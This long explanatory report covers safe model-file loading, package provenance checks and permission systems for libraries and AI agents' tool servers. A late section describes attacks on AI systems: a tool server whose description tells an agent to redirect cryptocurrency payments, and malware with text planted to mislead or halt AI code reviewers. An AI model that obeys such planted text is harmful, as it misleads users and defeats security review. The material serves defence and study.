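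A simple format can still have flaws. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the SafeTensors library did not properly compare the header with the size of the data that followed. Someone could append data to a valid file, and two programs might then read it as different models. This is a problem for anyone who needs to know which model they are running, but it is far less serious than letting the file call any Python function.

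Hugging Face released SafeTensors in September 2022, and by April 2026 it was the default format for distributing models on the company's site. That month the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The SafeTensors developers are working with the PyTorch team to use the format within PyTorch.

Old files remain in use, however. In March 2025, 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face had pickle models, while 33.9% had only SafeTensors models, according to Kellas and colleagues. Repositories with pickle models had 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered SafeTensors, so many of those users may never have opened the pickle file. Repositories with no SafeTensors version still had over 400 million downloads a month.

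Large organisations still publish new pickle files. Among the repositories from mid-2025 to mid-2026 that Qin and colleagues studied, IBM's most popular pickle model had 2.6 million monthly downloads and NVIDIA's had 1.5 million.

Pickle files can also reappear after a developer has moved to a safer format. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, three families of large language models, released their models in SafeTensors. Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of these models that came with an extra pickle file, which recorded the settings used for further training.

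### PyTorch's fixed list

People who still need pickle files can use PyTorch's weights-only loader, whose allowlist does not depend on which other library they use. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has used this loader by default unless the caller supplies a different pickle module.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the weights-only loader's default allowlist is too short. In March 2025, they found 4,553 popular repositories whose models were available only as pickle. They sampled the 1,500 most popular and could analyse the models in 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model used a callable that is not on the list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads that month.

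Only 36 callables caused all these rejections. Many came from major libraries such as NumPy, which handles numerical arrays, and Hugging Face's Transformers. This suggests that modestly extending the fixed list could allow many of the rejected models, if someone could show that the additions were safe.

Some developers turn the protection off instead. Flair's loading function disables the weights-only loader because flair models would otherwise fail, so a user who follows flair's instructions gets no restrictions. A policy generated from flair's source is clearly better than having none, even though an attacker could influence it by compromising flair.

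### Flaws in trusted code

Trusting a library means relying on its developers' competence as well as their honesty. PyTorch's weights-only loader has had serious bugs that let model files bypass its restrictions. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes one that allowed an attacker to run code on the victim's computer even with the weights-only setting on. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

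Another flaw became public in January 2026. A malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory during weights-only loading and possibly run code, according to *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the problem. A list of permitted names cannot prevent such an attack if the program that enforces the list mishandles the file's data.

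Other libraries add their own risks. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reports that the PyTorch Image Models library did not properly check saved models, so a malicious one could run code with the same rights as the program that opened it. Researchers reported the flaw in February 2026, and the advisory appeared in July. Version 1.0.26 fixes the flaw.

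Even a safe format for weights does not protect a model's other files, such as the configuration file that the Transformers library uses to set up the model. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes a flaw that let a malicious configuration file run code when someone loaded the model, even when the user had set the library not to trust code supplied with the model.

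These were mistakes by honest developers, and installing a newer version fixed them. Users therefore have a practical reason to trust new releases, because postponing updates for fear of an attacker leaves them exposed to known flaws for longer. But poisoned releases reach users by the same route as these fixes, so updating promptly also makes users more likely to install one.

### The fixed list also depends on a library

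PyTorch keeps its fixed list in one of its own source files, so an attacker who can alter PyTorch can add names to the list or remove the check. An attacker can also extend the list without compromising PyTorch, because any library running in the same program can call the function that lets users add names.

An attacker can also leave the list alone and replace the code behind one of its permitted names. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) found that the weights-only loader accepted 961 of 1,000 malicious test files after an installed package had made such a change. PickleBall has the same weakness.

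SafeTensors has no such list, but its users also need a library to read the file and run the model. If an attacker has altered that library, the file's harmless format does not stop the attacker's code from running. All three approaches therefore leave users exposed to a compromised library, which supports Kellas and colleagues' decision to treat the problem separately.

The approaches still differ in what a change to the source can do before anyone runs it. If someone adds a class to flair's repository, analysing the new source with PickleBall can produce a wider policy, even if the user never runs that source. The same change has no effect on PyTorch's fixed list unless the altered code runs, and a SafeTensors file has no policy to affect.

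## The case for checking where the code came from

Someone who trusts a library's developers can still check that their copy of the code is the one those developers released. PyPI, the signing service Sigstore and the SLSA specification all provide ways to do this. The reproducible-builds community works on making independent builds of the same source identical. This work is mostly about installing software, not computing policies from it, but it implies that policy generators should analyse only code whose origin someone can verify.

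The argument for checking where code came from starts with how packages reach a registry. In *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, Nesbitt (2026) contrasts registries such as PyPI with Debian, a Linux distribution that builds packages on its own machines from source that vetted packagers upload. PyPI receives finished package files, which a developer may have built on a laptop or a hosted service. A registry can sign those files, but the signature only shows that a download matches the upload. An attacker who uploads a file with a stolen password or token gets the same signature as the real developers. Evidence about where a file came from therefore has to come from the upload or the build.

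### Hashes in lock files

A lock file lists the exact version of every dependency that a program uses. To be secure, it also needs a hash of each package file. The installer hashes each file it downloads and stops if the result differs from the hash in the lock file. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match proves that the file has not changed since the lock file was created. PyPI's *Incident Report* warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not produce a secure lock file, because it records only names and versions.

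A version number is much weaker evidence than a hash. One version can have many package files, for different operating systems and versions of Python, and until July 2026 developers could add files to a release of any age. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version people had trusted for years. According to *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), PyPI closed this gap before any known attack had used it.

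Hashes cannot protect the first download of a new version. When a developer updates a lock file, the tool records the hash of whatever file the registry delivers. If that file is poisoned, later installs from that lock file will accept it because its hash matches. Many users also have no lock file. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of installs of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, fetched the latest version.

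### Short-lived upload credentials

Developers traditionally upload packages with an API token, a secret that works until someone revokes it. An attacker who copies the token can use it months later. PyPI introduced an alternative called Trusted Publishing in April 2023. The developer registers an automated workflow with PyPI, such as the file `release.yml` in the project's GitHub repository. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed proof of its identity. PyPI checks this proof against the registration and issues a short-lived upload token with narrow permissions.

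By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing, and over 20% of the year's uploads came through it, according to PyPI (2025).

Trusted Publishing makes stolen tokens less useful, but anyone who can take over the workflow can publish a release. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, examined security advisories for npm, the main JavaScript registry, and counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. To reduce this risk, PyPI recommends requiring a person to approve each release in the workflow. Projects also need to revoke their old API tokens, because PyPI still accepts them after a project adopts Trusted Publishing.

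### Attestations and public logs

GitHub's proof of identity is secret, so PyPI cannot show it to users. Without further evidence, they would have to take PyPI's word for which workflow uploaded a file. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains how Sigstore solves this problem:

1. The workflow creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. It sends the public key and a proof of its identity to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
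3. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the public key to the workflow.
4. The workflow uses the private key to sign a statement containing the package file's name and hash.

The workflow can then discard the private key, so developers have no long-term signing key to protect. Users still have to trust Fulcio, but two public logs limit how much trust is needed. One lists the certificates Fulcio issues, and the other, called Rekor, lists the signatures made with them. If Fulcio gave an attacker a certificate in a project's name, the project could find it in the certificate log. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains that an attestation counts as verified only if it comes with proof that both logs contain the relevant entries.

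PyPI accepts two types of attestation. A publish attestation identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded the file. A SLSA build provenance attestation links the file to a source commit, a build platform and the build instructions. By default, the standard GitHub workflow for publishing to PyPI produces only a publish attestation. Nesbitt found that even pip's wheel for version 26.2.2 has only a publish attestation.

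A commit can often be recovered from a publish attestation too, because the certificate contains details of the workflow run. However, the commit may not match the released code. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) gives the example of freezegun, a testing library. The attestation for version 1.5.2 pointed to the commit that had started the release workflow, but the workflow then made another commit to change the version number. When the researchers' tool rebuilt the package from the attested commit, it got version 1.5.1.

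This discrepancy was harmless, but a release workflow can change any file before building the package. A policy generator that fetches the attested commit may therefore analyse slightly different code from what users install. A safer generator would verify the attestation for a wheel and then analyse the Python files inside that wheel.

### Verifying one file

PyPI documents the verification process with a demonstration package called sampleproject. To check the wheel for version 4.0.0, a verifier takes these steps:

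1. Download the wheel and its attestation.
2. Check that the certificate comes from Sigstore and names the expected publisher, here the workflow `release.yml` in the repository `pypa/sampleproject`. The certificate was valid for only ten minutes on 6 November 2024, so the verifier also needs evidence of when the workflow signed the statement. Rekor's entry dates from one second after the certificate became valid.
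3. Use the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the statement.
4. Decode the statement, then compare the file name and SHA-256 hash in it with those of the downloaded wheel.
5. Check that PyPI supports this type of attestation. A publish attestation needs no further processing because it has no other content.

If any step fails, the verifier should reject the attestation and stop using the file.

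A tool called pypi-attestations does most of the checking. ONNX, a project that maintains a common format for machine learning models, gives users a command for verifying its releases. The user supplies the wheel's name and the ONNX repository's address.

The repository's address matters because cryptography cannot determine which repository a package should come from, and an attacker can produce a valid attestation from their own. Users can look up the right repository themselves, or accept the first one they see and investigate if it changes. A standard lock file format, `pylock.toml`, can store the expected publisher, but snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* advises users to have code that compares the stored publisher with the registry's information. When PyPI launched attestations in 2024, the attestation standard did not define how installers such as pip should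 verify them.

The comparison also has to ignore routine changes. The identity in a Sigstore certificate includes the Git branch or tag, and many projects create a new tag for each release. Santos-Grueiro studied PyPI packages with at least two signed releases and found that an exact comparison would have raised an alert for 83.7% of them. Accepting any tag reduced this to 14.0%.

Since November 2026, PyPI's project pages have also displayed warnings when only some of a release's files have attestations, when its files come from different repositories, or when a project changes its publisher or stops providing attestations (Help Net Security, *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, 2026). These warnings help people who visit the page, but an automated installation or policy generator needs its own check.

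### How many packages have attestations

The answer depends heavily on which packages one counts:

| Period | What the researchers or PyPI counted | Share with attestations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The 360 most-downloaded PyPI packages | 5% |
| 2025 | All files uploaded to PyPI that year | 17% |
| April 2024 to September 2026 | A sample of PyPI packages with at least four releases in the period | 40%, on at least one release |
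| 2026 | The latest package files on PyPI and three other registries | 2.0 to 6.6%, depending on the registry |

The first figure is from Trail of Bits, the second from PyPI, the third from Santos-Grueiro and the last from *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026). Registries contain many packages that nobody has updated for years, which probably explains most of the difference between the last two figures. PyPI (2026) notes that a missing attestation is normal for older releases and is not evidence that a file is malicious.

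None of these figures counts machine learning packages separately. ONNX provides attestations, and Ultralytics was already providing them when attackers compromised it in 2024. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after it was compromised in 2026. These examples show that machine learning projects can use the system, but not how many do.

A generator that refused all code without an attestation would therefore reject most packages on PyPI, but a much smaller share of the actively maintained ones. A user who needs only one or two model libraries could check whether those projects provide attestations before adopting such a rule.

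### Grading the build and the source

An attestation is only as reliable as the system that produced it. A build step that can read the signing key, for example, can sign a false statement. SLSA's *Build* grades build systems by how difficult they make this kind of forgery:

| Level | Main requirement | Tampering it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the build worked | None, since the record is easy to forge |
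| L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Changes after the build |
| L3 | A platform that also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from build steps | Changes during the build |

An attacker who can run code inside the build may find it easy to forge the record at L2, but forging it at L3 would require exploiting a weakness that, according to SLSA, is beyond most adversaries. A publish attestation does not describe the build, so it cannot establish any of these levels on its own.

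SLSA's Build levels start from whatever source the build receives, but version 1.2 of SLSA also has a Source Track, which covers how the source was produced. The track's second level concerns the history and provenance of each revision, and its third requires the repository to enforce its controls continuously. A policy generator could use this information to reject a commit that bypassed the project's normal process.

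However, under SLSA the project's owner decides both what the normal process is and what the software is meant to do. A good Source grade is therefore evidence that a change followed the project's rules, but it does not show that the change is safe. The grade is more useful if those rules require careful review.

### Rebuilding the package

Someone who does not want to trust the original build can repeat it. A build is reproducible if another person with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same bytes. If an attacker added code during the original build, an uncompromised rebuild from the public source would produce a different file.

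Solarin and colleagues point out that anyone rebuilding a package first has to find out which source, tools and instructions the developer used, and PyPI often has no complete record of these. In their sample of PyPI packages without attestations, their automated system rebuilt only 49.1%. Of those rebuilds, 64.6% matched the published file, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps and documentation. Overall, the system could verify about 32% of the packages.

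The researchers verified a much larger share of packages with attestations, but the attestations themselves accounted for little of the difference. The share was already 39.9 percentage points higher with the same method, which ignored the attestations. Reading the source commit from the attestations added only another 3.6 points. Projects that provide attestations seem to have more orderly build processes.

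Google's OSS Rebuild does this work for users by inferring how to build a package, running the build and comparing the result with the published file. Willison's *Introducing OSS Rebuild* quotes Google's explanation that the comparison first removes unstable details, such as differences in compression. If the files match, OSS Rebuild publishes SLSA provenance for the package. This can provide evidence even for old packages whose developers never created an attestation, and Google argues that users no longer have to rely on the security of the developer's build system. However, Google's *OSS Rebuild* covers only the most popular packages in each registry.

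Dietrich and White tested OSS Rebuild and Macaron, a similar tool from Oracle, on 10,449 releases of popular PyPI packages:

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a wheel | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Python files matched the chosen source, of those rebuilt | 5,960 (83.9%) | 5,541 (93.8%) |
| Wheel was identical byte for byte, of those rebuilt | 1,092 (15.4%) | 1,131 (19.1%) |

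Small differences explain many of the failed matches. For example, a wheel records which version of the build tool produced it, so a newer version changes the file even if the library's code stays the same. That change also alters the wheel's list of hashes. The researchers wrote a tool that allows for such differences. Among rebuilds with matching Python files, they used it to show that the wheels were equivalent for 60.2% of Macaron's rebuilds and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's.

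A policy generator like PickleBall's may not need a full rebuild, because it reads Python source and most wheels contain that source. It could compare the Python files in the wheel with those in the repository, as Dietrich and White did. This is easier than reproducing the whole wheel, and it would reveal a `GreetingModel` that someone had added only to the package file. Dietrich and White's comparison ignores comments, but a comparison for PickleBall would have to include them, because its policies can depend on type information in comments.

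A more serious gap is that neither rebuilding tool handles wheels with compiled components, so Dietrich and White excluded 317 packages from their test. Solarin and colleagues tried such packages and found that they verified far less often than pure Python ones, because the result depends on the exact compiler and its settings. PyTorch, whose origin matters most to PickleBall's policies, contains a lot of compiled code, so it is among the hardest libraries to check by rebuilding.

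### A proposal for binding policies to code

These checks establish where a library came from, but PickleBall's loader compares only names, so it cannot verify that its policy belongs to the installed library. A signed record could link the policy to the exact code. This is still a proposal, because PickleBall has no such record and it is unclear whether any other policy tool does.

For the original toy library, the record might contain:

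```
package file:         toylib-1.0-py3-none-any.whl
package hash:         SHA-256 of that file
analysed source:      SHA-256 of the source the generator read
dependencies:         name and SHA-256 of each package file
generator:            version and SHA-256
model class:          Model
allowed imports:      Model, read_weights_to_tensor
allowed invocations:  read_weights_to_tensor
```

PyPI's existing attestation format could also hold a policy. Each signed statement has one field for the file's name and hash and another for additional content. Publish attestations leave the second field empty, but a policy attestation could put the policy there.

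Before using the policy, the loader would check the signature and compare the installed library and its dependencies with the record. Pip unpacks a wheel during installation, so the loader would need hashes of the individual files as well as of the wheel. It would have to finish these checks before importing the library, since the import could run code that interferes with them. If anything did not match, the loader would refuse to load the model.

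If an attacker edited `read_weights_to_tensor` in the package file but left the repository clean, the loader would detect that the installed code differs from the analysed code. The same check would stop someone from using an old PyTorch policy with a new, poisoned release.

The record would also have to account for edits made before the analysis, like those Kellas and colleagues made for Joern, because the edited files no longer match the installed files' hashes. It could list those edits separately so that others could inspect and repeat them.

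File hashes cannot detect changes made in memory. After the check, a different package in the same program could replace a permitted function, and the files on disk would still match the record. Pradhan and colleagues tested an attack of this kind against PyTorch's weights-only loader.

If the library's release workflow generates and signs the policy, an attacker who controls the workflow can sign a bad one. Policies would be harder to forge if an independent service ran the generator, much as OSS Rebuild repeats builds, and signed the result.

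Strict matching would be inconvenient because each release, and often each wheel, would need a new record. Generating a policy is quick, so most of the work would be distributing the records and handling exceptions.

The JavaScript installer pnpm shows how much trouble exceptions can cause. It has an optional rule that rejects a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found that this rule blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. A single release, a legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of these failures. Of 4,516 public repositories that used the rule, 37.1% had exempted some releases from it. A PickleBall user whose model stopped loading after a security update would be similarly tempted to make an exception.

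### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Ken Thompson described the classic problem with relying on source code in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Thompson imagined altering a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would find the extra code, so the altered compiler would also recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. The extra code could then be deleted from the source, and new copies of the compiler would still contain it.

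The attacker could then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source. People could read the clean source, but compiling it with the altered compiler would produce a compiler that contained both tricks again. Thompson concluded that inspecting source code is not enough, because people also have to trust whoever made the tools that process it.

This is a problem for rebuilds too. Two people who use the same corrupted compiler can get identical files from clean source, and both files will contain the attacker's code. The match rules out tampering that affected only one of the builds.

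David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, which he presented in 2005, offers a partial reply. It uses a second, independent compiler to test the suspect one. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *S* its source code and *T* the independent compiler. Write *X*(*S*) for the program that compiler *X* produces from *S*. The test has two stages:

1. Compile *S* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B* = *T*(*S*).
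2. Compile *S* with *B* to get *C* = *B*(*S*), then compare *C* with *A*.

*B* will usually have different bytes from *A*, because *T* translates code in its own way. But if *A* faithfully corresponds to *S*, then *A* and *B* should behave the same, so they should produce the same output when compiling *S*. If *A* was made by compiling *S* with an uncompromised copy of *A*, then *C* should match *A* exactly.

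A match is strong evidence that *A* contains nothing absent from *S*, provided that builds give consistent results and *T* has no hidden trick that affects this test. A mismatch could come from an attack or from an innocent cause, such as a timestamp in the output.

A policy generator could be corrupted as Thompson's compiler was. It could then read the clean toy library and still add `say_hello` to the list. The proposed record therefore identifies the generator as well as the source. Other people could run a trusted copy of the same version on the same source and compare the lists. They could also use an independently written generator, although the two may infer different types and produce different lists even if neither is corrupted.

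Neither Wheeler's method nor a second generator can show whether the source code is malicious. If an attacker gets `GreetingModel` into the official repository, the developers' workflow can build it, Sigstore can certify the workflow's signature, and an independent rebuild can match the original. Two uncompromised generators would both add `say_hello` to the policy.

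## The case for a policy the library did not write

A policy computed from a library's source code lets that code determine its own limits, even if users verify where the source came from. The policy could instead come from an earlier version of the library, a record of what a program has needed in practice, or the user, none of which a new release can alter.

Researchers have tried all of these, mostly to limit what packages and AI agents' tools can do on a computer, such as opening files or connecting to the internet. PickleBall is narrower in scope and limits what a model file may call. Someone has to write the policy in either case, and the experiments give some idea of the drawbacks of each choice.

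### Permissions for each package

Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and its users get most of their libraries from npm. As in Python, every package in a program normally has all the rights of that program. Ferreira, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System*, proposed giving each package its own permissions instead. They defined four:

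- "Network" lets a package communicate with other computers.
- "Filesystem" lets it read, write and delete files.
- "Process" lets it start and control other programs.
- "All" includes the other three and adds language features that could get around the limits, such as running text as code.

A package's developer declares the permissions it needs, and anyone who installs the package must accept them. The library's developers still write the policy, so an attacker who takes over the package can edit it, but permissions added in an update have no effect until the user accepts them. A package must also have every permission its dependencies have, so it cannot use a more privileged package to do forbidden work.

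A modified version of Node.js enforces the permissions. It checks them whenever one package imports another, and it rewrites parts of a package's code to guard a few dangerous properties. This slowed 20 command-line programs by 0.2% on average.

To test the system, the researchers replayed three real attacks. They worked out which permissions each package's last clean version had needed and gave the malicious version the same ones. None of the clean versions had needed any, and the system contained all three attacks. For example, the malicious version of eslint-scope ran a script during installation to steal developers' npm credentials, but it could not import the modules for files and network connections.

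A patient attacker might do better. In another of the three attacks, someone published the package electron-native-notify with useful features, waited for a cryptocurrency wallet to adopt it, and then released an update to steal the wallet users' money. npm's security team discovered the update. If the first version had included a feature that needed network access, users would probably have accepted that permission long before the attack.

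Many packages also need too much access for the system to restrain them. Of about 604,000 npm packages, 31.9% needed no permissions, but 58.7% needed "all", in most cases only because a dependency did. Among the 100 packages with the most stars on GitHub, which tend to be larger, 85% needed "all".

Ferreira and colleagues looked at 5,042 updates made in 2018 to the 100 most depended-on packages and all their dependencies, and found that only 27 (0.5%) needed more permissions than the previous version. However, about a third of the updates were to packages that already needed "all" permissions and so could not need more.

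### Freezing the policy before an attack

Ohm, Pohl and Boes (2023), in *You Can Run But You Can't Hide*, removed both the developer's declaration and the user's approval. Their tool analyses the source code of a version that the user already trusts, along with all its dependencies, and computes what each package uses. A modified Node.js then enforces the result as a policy on later versions. This frozen policy still comes from source code, but the code predates the attack.

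The policy is more detailed than the four npm permissions. It lists which of Node.js's built-in modules and global objects each package uses, and can list individual functions. If a later version of a package tries to use a module not on its list, Node.js supplies a dummy object whose functions do nothing. A new dependency has no list, so it gets no modules.

The researchers tested ten historical attacks in which someone had put malicious code into an established npm package. The frozen policies stopped nine, and the researchers could not trigger the malicious behaviour in the tenth. One of the nine, in conventional-changelog, tried to download and run a cryptocurrency miner. To do so, it needed the module that starts other programs, which the last clean version had not used. In five of the nine cases the program crashed because the dummy objects were too crude to replace the real ones.

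Honest developers also start using new modules. Ohm and colleagues went through past updates to the 1,000 most depended-on npm packages, which they assumed to be harmless, and counted how many needed something that the previous version had not:

| Type of update | Needed a new module or global object | Needed anything new, counting individual functions |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (bug fixes) | 14.7% | 20.3% |
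| Minor (new features) | 40.2% | 49.6% |
| Major (incompatible changes) | 62.5% | 65.9% |

These figures are upper limits on how many updates a frozen policy would break, since a program may never use the part of a package that needs the new module. Even so, the researchers consider the rate for patches too high for practical use. The more detailed policies rejected more legitimate updates without stopping more of the attacks.

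The rates are far above the 0.5% that Ferreira and colleagues found, probably in large part because the policies are more detailed. If a policy has only four permissions, a package that can already use the network can adopt a second networking module without anyone noticing. A policy that lists modules separately would flag the change.

Keeping the old policy may break part of a legitimate update that needs something it does not allow. If the tool instead recomputes the policy automatically, the policy is no longer frozen, and an attacker can widen it just as with PickleBall. A changed policy may serve as a warning, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the change.

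Code can also get around the enforcement. It does not cover ES modules, a newer format for JavaScript code that 13.3% of the 1,000 packages used. It also does not cover add-ons written in C++ or any separate program that a package has permission to start.

### Learning permissions from a running program

Source code shows what a library could do, which is often much more than a particular program needs. For Java programs, Amusuo, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *ZTDJAVA*, proposed Zero-Trust Dependencies, an approach in which a dependency has no access to files, the network or other programs without explicit permission. Their tool finds the necessary permissions by watching the program run:

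1. Engineers run the program on typical tasks.
2. The tool intercepts four kinds of operation: reading a file, writing a file, connecting to another computer and starting a program.
3. For each operation, it examines the call stack, the chain of functions that led to the operation.
4. It gives every dependency in that chain permission for the operation, and records the particular file, address or command.

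When the tool later enforces the policy, an operation goes ahead only if every dependency in the chain has permission. A malicious dependency therefore cannot use a more privileged one to reach a forbidden file.

Libraries may use only a small part of what their code can do. In nine Java applications with 103 dependencies in total, 46 dependencies contained code that could read files, but only four read any while the applications ran. Fifteen could run operating system commands, but none did. A policy based on the source code would have been far more permissive than one based on this observed behavior.

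Amusuo and colleagues reproduced attacks on 15 known vulnerabilities in small test programs, and the tool blocked all of them. It also blocked the attacks when the researchers put nine of the vulnerable libraries into real applications and learned the policies from those applications' ordinary workloads. The median application needed policies for only five dependencies, and the median slowdown was close to zero.

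All 15 vulnerabilities were accidental flaws. The researchers' threat model includes attackers who control a dependency's source code, but they did not test a poisoned release. An attacker who knows about the tool might exploit some of its gaps:

- It does not control native code, meaning code compiled for the processor instead of for Java's own runtime.
- It can lose track of who requested an operation when independent threads pass data to each other.
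- It recognises a dependency by the beginning of its class names, so a malicious package could imitate another package's names and inherit its permissions.

The tool may also block legitimate behaviour that did not occur during the test runs, such as a rarely used export feature. Engineers can make it send alerts instead of blocking, but then an attack goes ahead while someone investigates.

A policy based on observed behavior, like a frozen policy, has to come from a clean version of the library. If engineers record a poisoned release and its malicious code acts during the test run, the tool will list the attacker's operations as ones the library legitimately needs.

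### What this would mean for loading models

PickleBall's users could freeze a policy without any new technology. A user could compute the toy library's policy before an attacker adds `GreetingModel` and keep using that policy after installing the poisoned release. A model file that calls `say_hello` would still fail, and older models would load as before. The FlagEmbedding update suggests that this can work with real libraries, since the same test models loaded under the old and new policies. Models that need a newly added class would fail until someone approved a new policy.

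Real models use only a small fraction of the imports that PickleBall permits, so a policy based on observed imports would be much shorter. But a list of the imports used by the Ultralytics test models would reject any benign model with a type of layer that the test models lacked.

Neither policy helps if the attacker changes the code of `read_weights_to_tensor`, because the function's name is still on the list. Limits on the library itself could help. If the function has only ever read local files, code that sends passwords to another computer would need a permission that the function has never used.

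This works best for small libraries that need few permissions, unlike the main machine learning libraries. PyTorch reads and writes files, can download models and can start compilers. Permissions broad enough for all of PyTorch would also allow many attacks. Ohm and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can look for a package that already has the necessary capabilities. The Node.js system and the Java tool also could not control PyTorch's compiled code.

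Permissions for particular files and addresses, like those in the Java tool, would let an attacker do less. Nobody has tested any of these three systems on Python libraries, although Ohm and colleagues planned to adapt theirs.

### AgentBound's manifests

AgentBound restricts tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Many of these servers run directly on the user's computer with all the user's rights. AgentBound lists the access a server needs in a manifest. A language model writes five drafts of the manifest from the server's code and documentation, and a stronger model merges them.

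The user also approves particular folders and internet addresses when the server starts, and an isolated Docker container enforces the resulting limits. AgentBound stops the server if the agent requests a kind of access that is not in the manifest.

For example, a manifest might declare that a server needs to read files, and the user might then approve only the folder that contains one project. The manifest sets the outer limit, so poisoned source code could widen that limit, but the user still chooses the folder.

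The language model can pick only from a fixed list of permissions, such as reading files, using the network or capturing the screen, and it has to give a reason for each choice. *AgentBound* reports that 80.9% of the manifests were correct without changes, but this figure is based on few replies. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 popular servers, and about three quarters did not respond. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The 80.9% appears to be the 17 acceptances out of 21 final verdicts. Developers who found the manifest accurate may also have been more or less likely to reply than those who didn't, which would bias the figure.

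In a more thorough check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. Each manifest had 17 yes-or-no entries, and the automatic versions matched 787 of the 816 entries, or 96.4%. Most servers need only a few kinds of access, so many of the matches were entries marked "no" in both versions. The two manifests were identical for 28 of the 48 servers. Most of the differences occurred because the language model missed a kind of access that the server needed, which would block legitimate behaviour rather than help an attacker.

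The generator ignores dependency files because large repositories would otherwise contain too much text for the model. Malicious code in a dependency therefore cannot widen the manifest, and the container would block that code if it needed a kind of access the server did not have. But the generator can also miss access that a legitimate dependency needs.

AgentBound is weaker during installation. The container downloads and installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so malicious installation code could contact any address. Docker normally attaches folders when a container starts, so that code could probably also read the folders the user had approved and send their contents elsewhere.

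### Malicious servers with honest manifests

The researchers tested AgentBound on four malicious servers from a public collection. They used manifests that the language model had generated from the harmless originals, and checked them by hand. This was a test of frozen policies, and the results were mixed:

| Server | Malicious behaviour | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Contacts the attacker's address instead of Google's | Yes |
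| Weather | Switches to a different internet address | Yes |
| Time | Its description tells the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another tool | No |
| WeChat | Lets an attacker manipulate its database queries | No |

AgentBound could not stop the last two because they stayed within permitted access. The time server could succeed without touching any files or contacting a new address, as long as the agent accepted its description as true.

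The manifest alone did not stop the Google Maps attack either. An honest maps server needs the network, so its manifest includes network access. Restricting the server to a specific address, `maps.googleapis.com`, blocked the attack. This suggests the general list of capabilities may matter less than the details a user approves.

Some of those details can also come from the source code. AgentBound lets developers put fixed addresses in the manifest, and its generator has instructions to add them. If the generator had read the poisoned maps server's code, it might have listed the attacker's address as one that the server always needs. The experiments do not settle this, because the researchers never generated a manifest from malicious source. They wrote the manifests for the other malicious servers by hand, including the one for a server that tried to steal a cryptographic key.

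### Text aimed at AI reviewers

Source code contains comments and other text that do not affect what the program does. An ordinary program analyser ignores them, but they may mislead a generator based on a language model.

Attackers have started to take advantage of this. Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious software, found an npm package that posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool and contained a sentence telling AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. The program never used the sentence, so it was presumably there for a model to read. The package had 18,988 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2025). The sentence is evidence of the attacker's intent, but not that it fooled any scanner, and Koi Security's own model flagged it as suspicious.

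Other attackers try to stop the review. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes malicious files containing text that triggers a model's safety rules, so that the model refuses to read the rest. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) also drew attention to this practice. A refusal is dangerous if the tool carries on as though it had found nothing, but less harmful if the tool treats it as a failed check and blocks the code.

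Planted text has also worked in experiments. *ALIBI* (2026) found that comments could mislead models looking for security flaws, even though the comments did not change how the programs behaved. Warning the model in its instructions gave limited protection. Removing the comments before review and isolating parts of the system helped much more.

The models in these experiments searched for flaws, which is a different task from that of AgentBound's generator. The generator's fixed vocabulary would prevent planted text from adding a new kind of permission, but the text could still lead the model to include an existing kind that the server doesn't need. Stripping comments would be a sensible precaution, but the generator also reads documentation, and variable names can also be misleading.

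PickleBall's generator follows fixed rules, so it cannot be persuaded in this way. It is still vulnerable to malicious code that fits those rules, as the toy library shows.

### Analysis that describes and a user who decides

A system can analyse a tool's source code without letting the result determine what is permitted. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a conventional program analyser, not a language model, to find a tool's effects, such as writing files or sending data over the network. The analyser summarises these effects in a synopsis, and a separate policy on the user's side determines whether they are acceptable.

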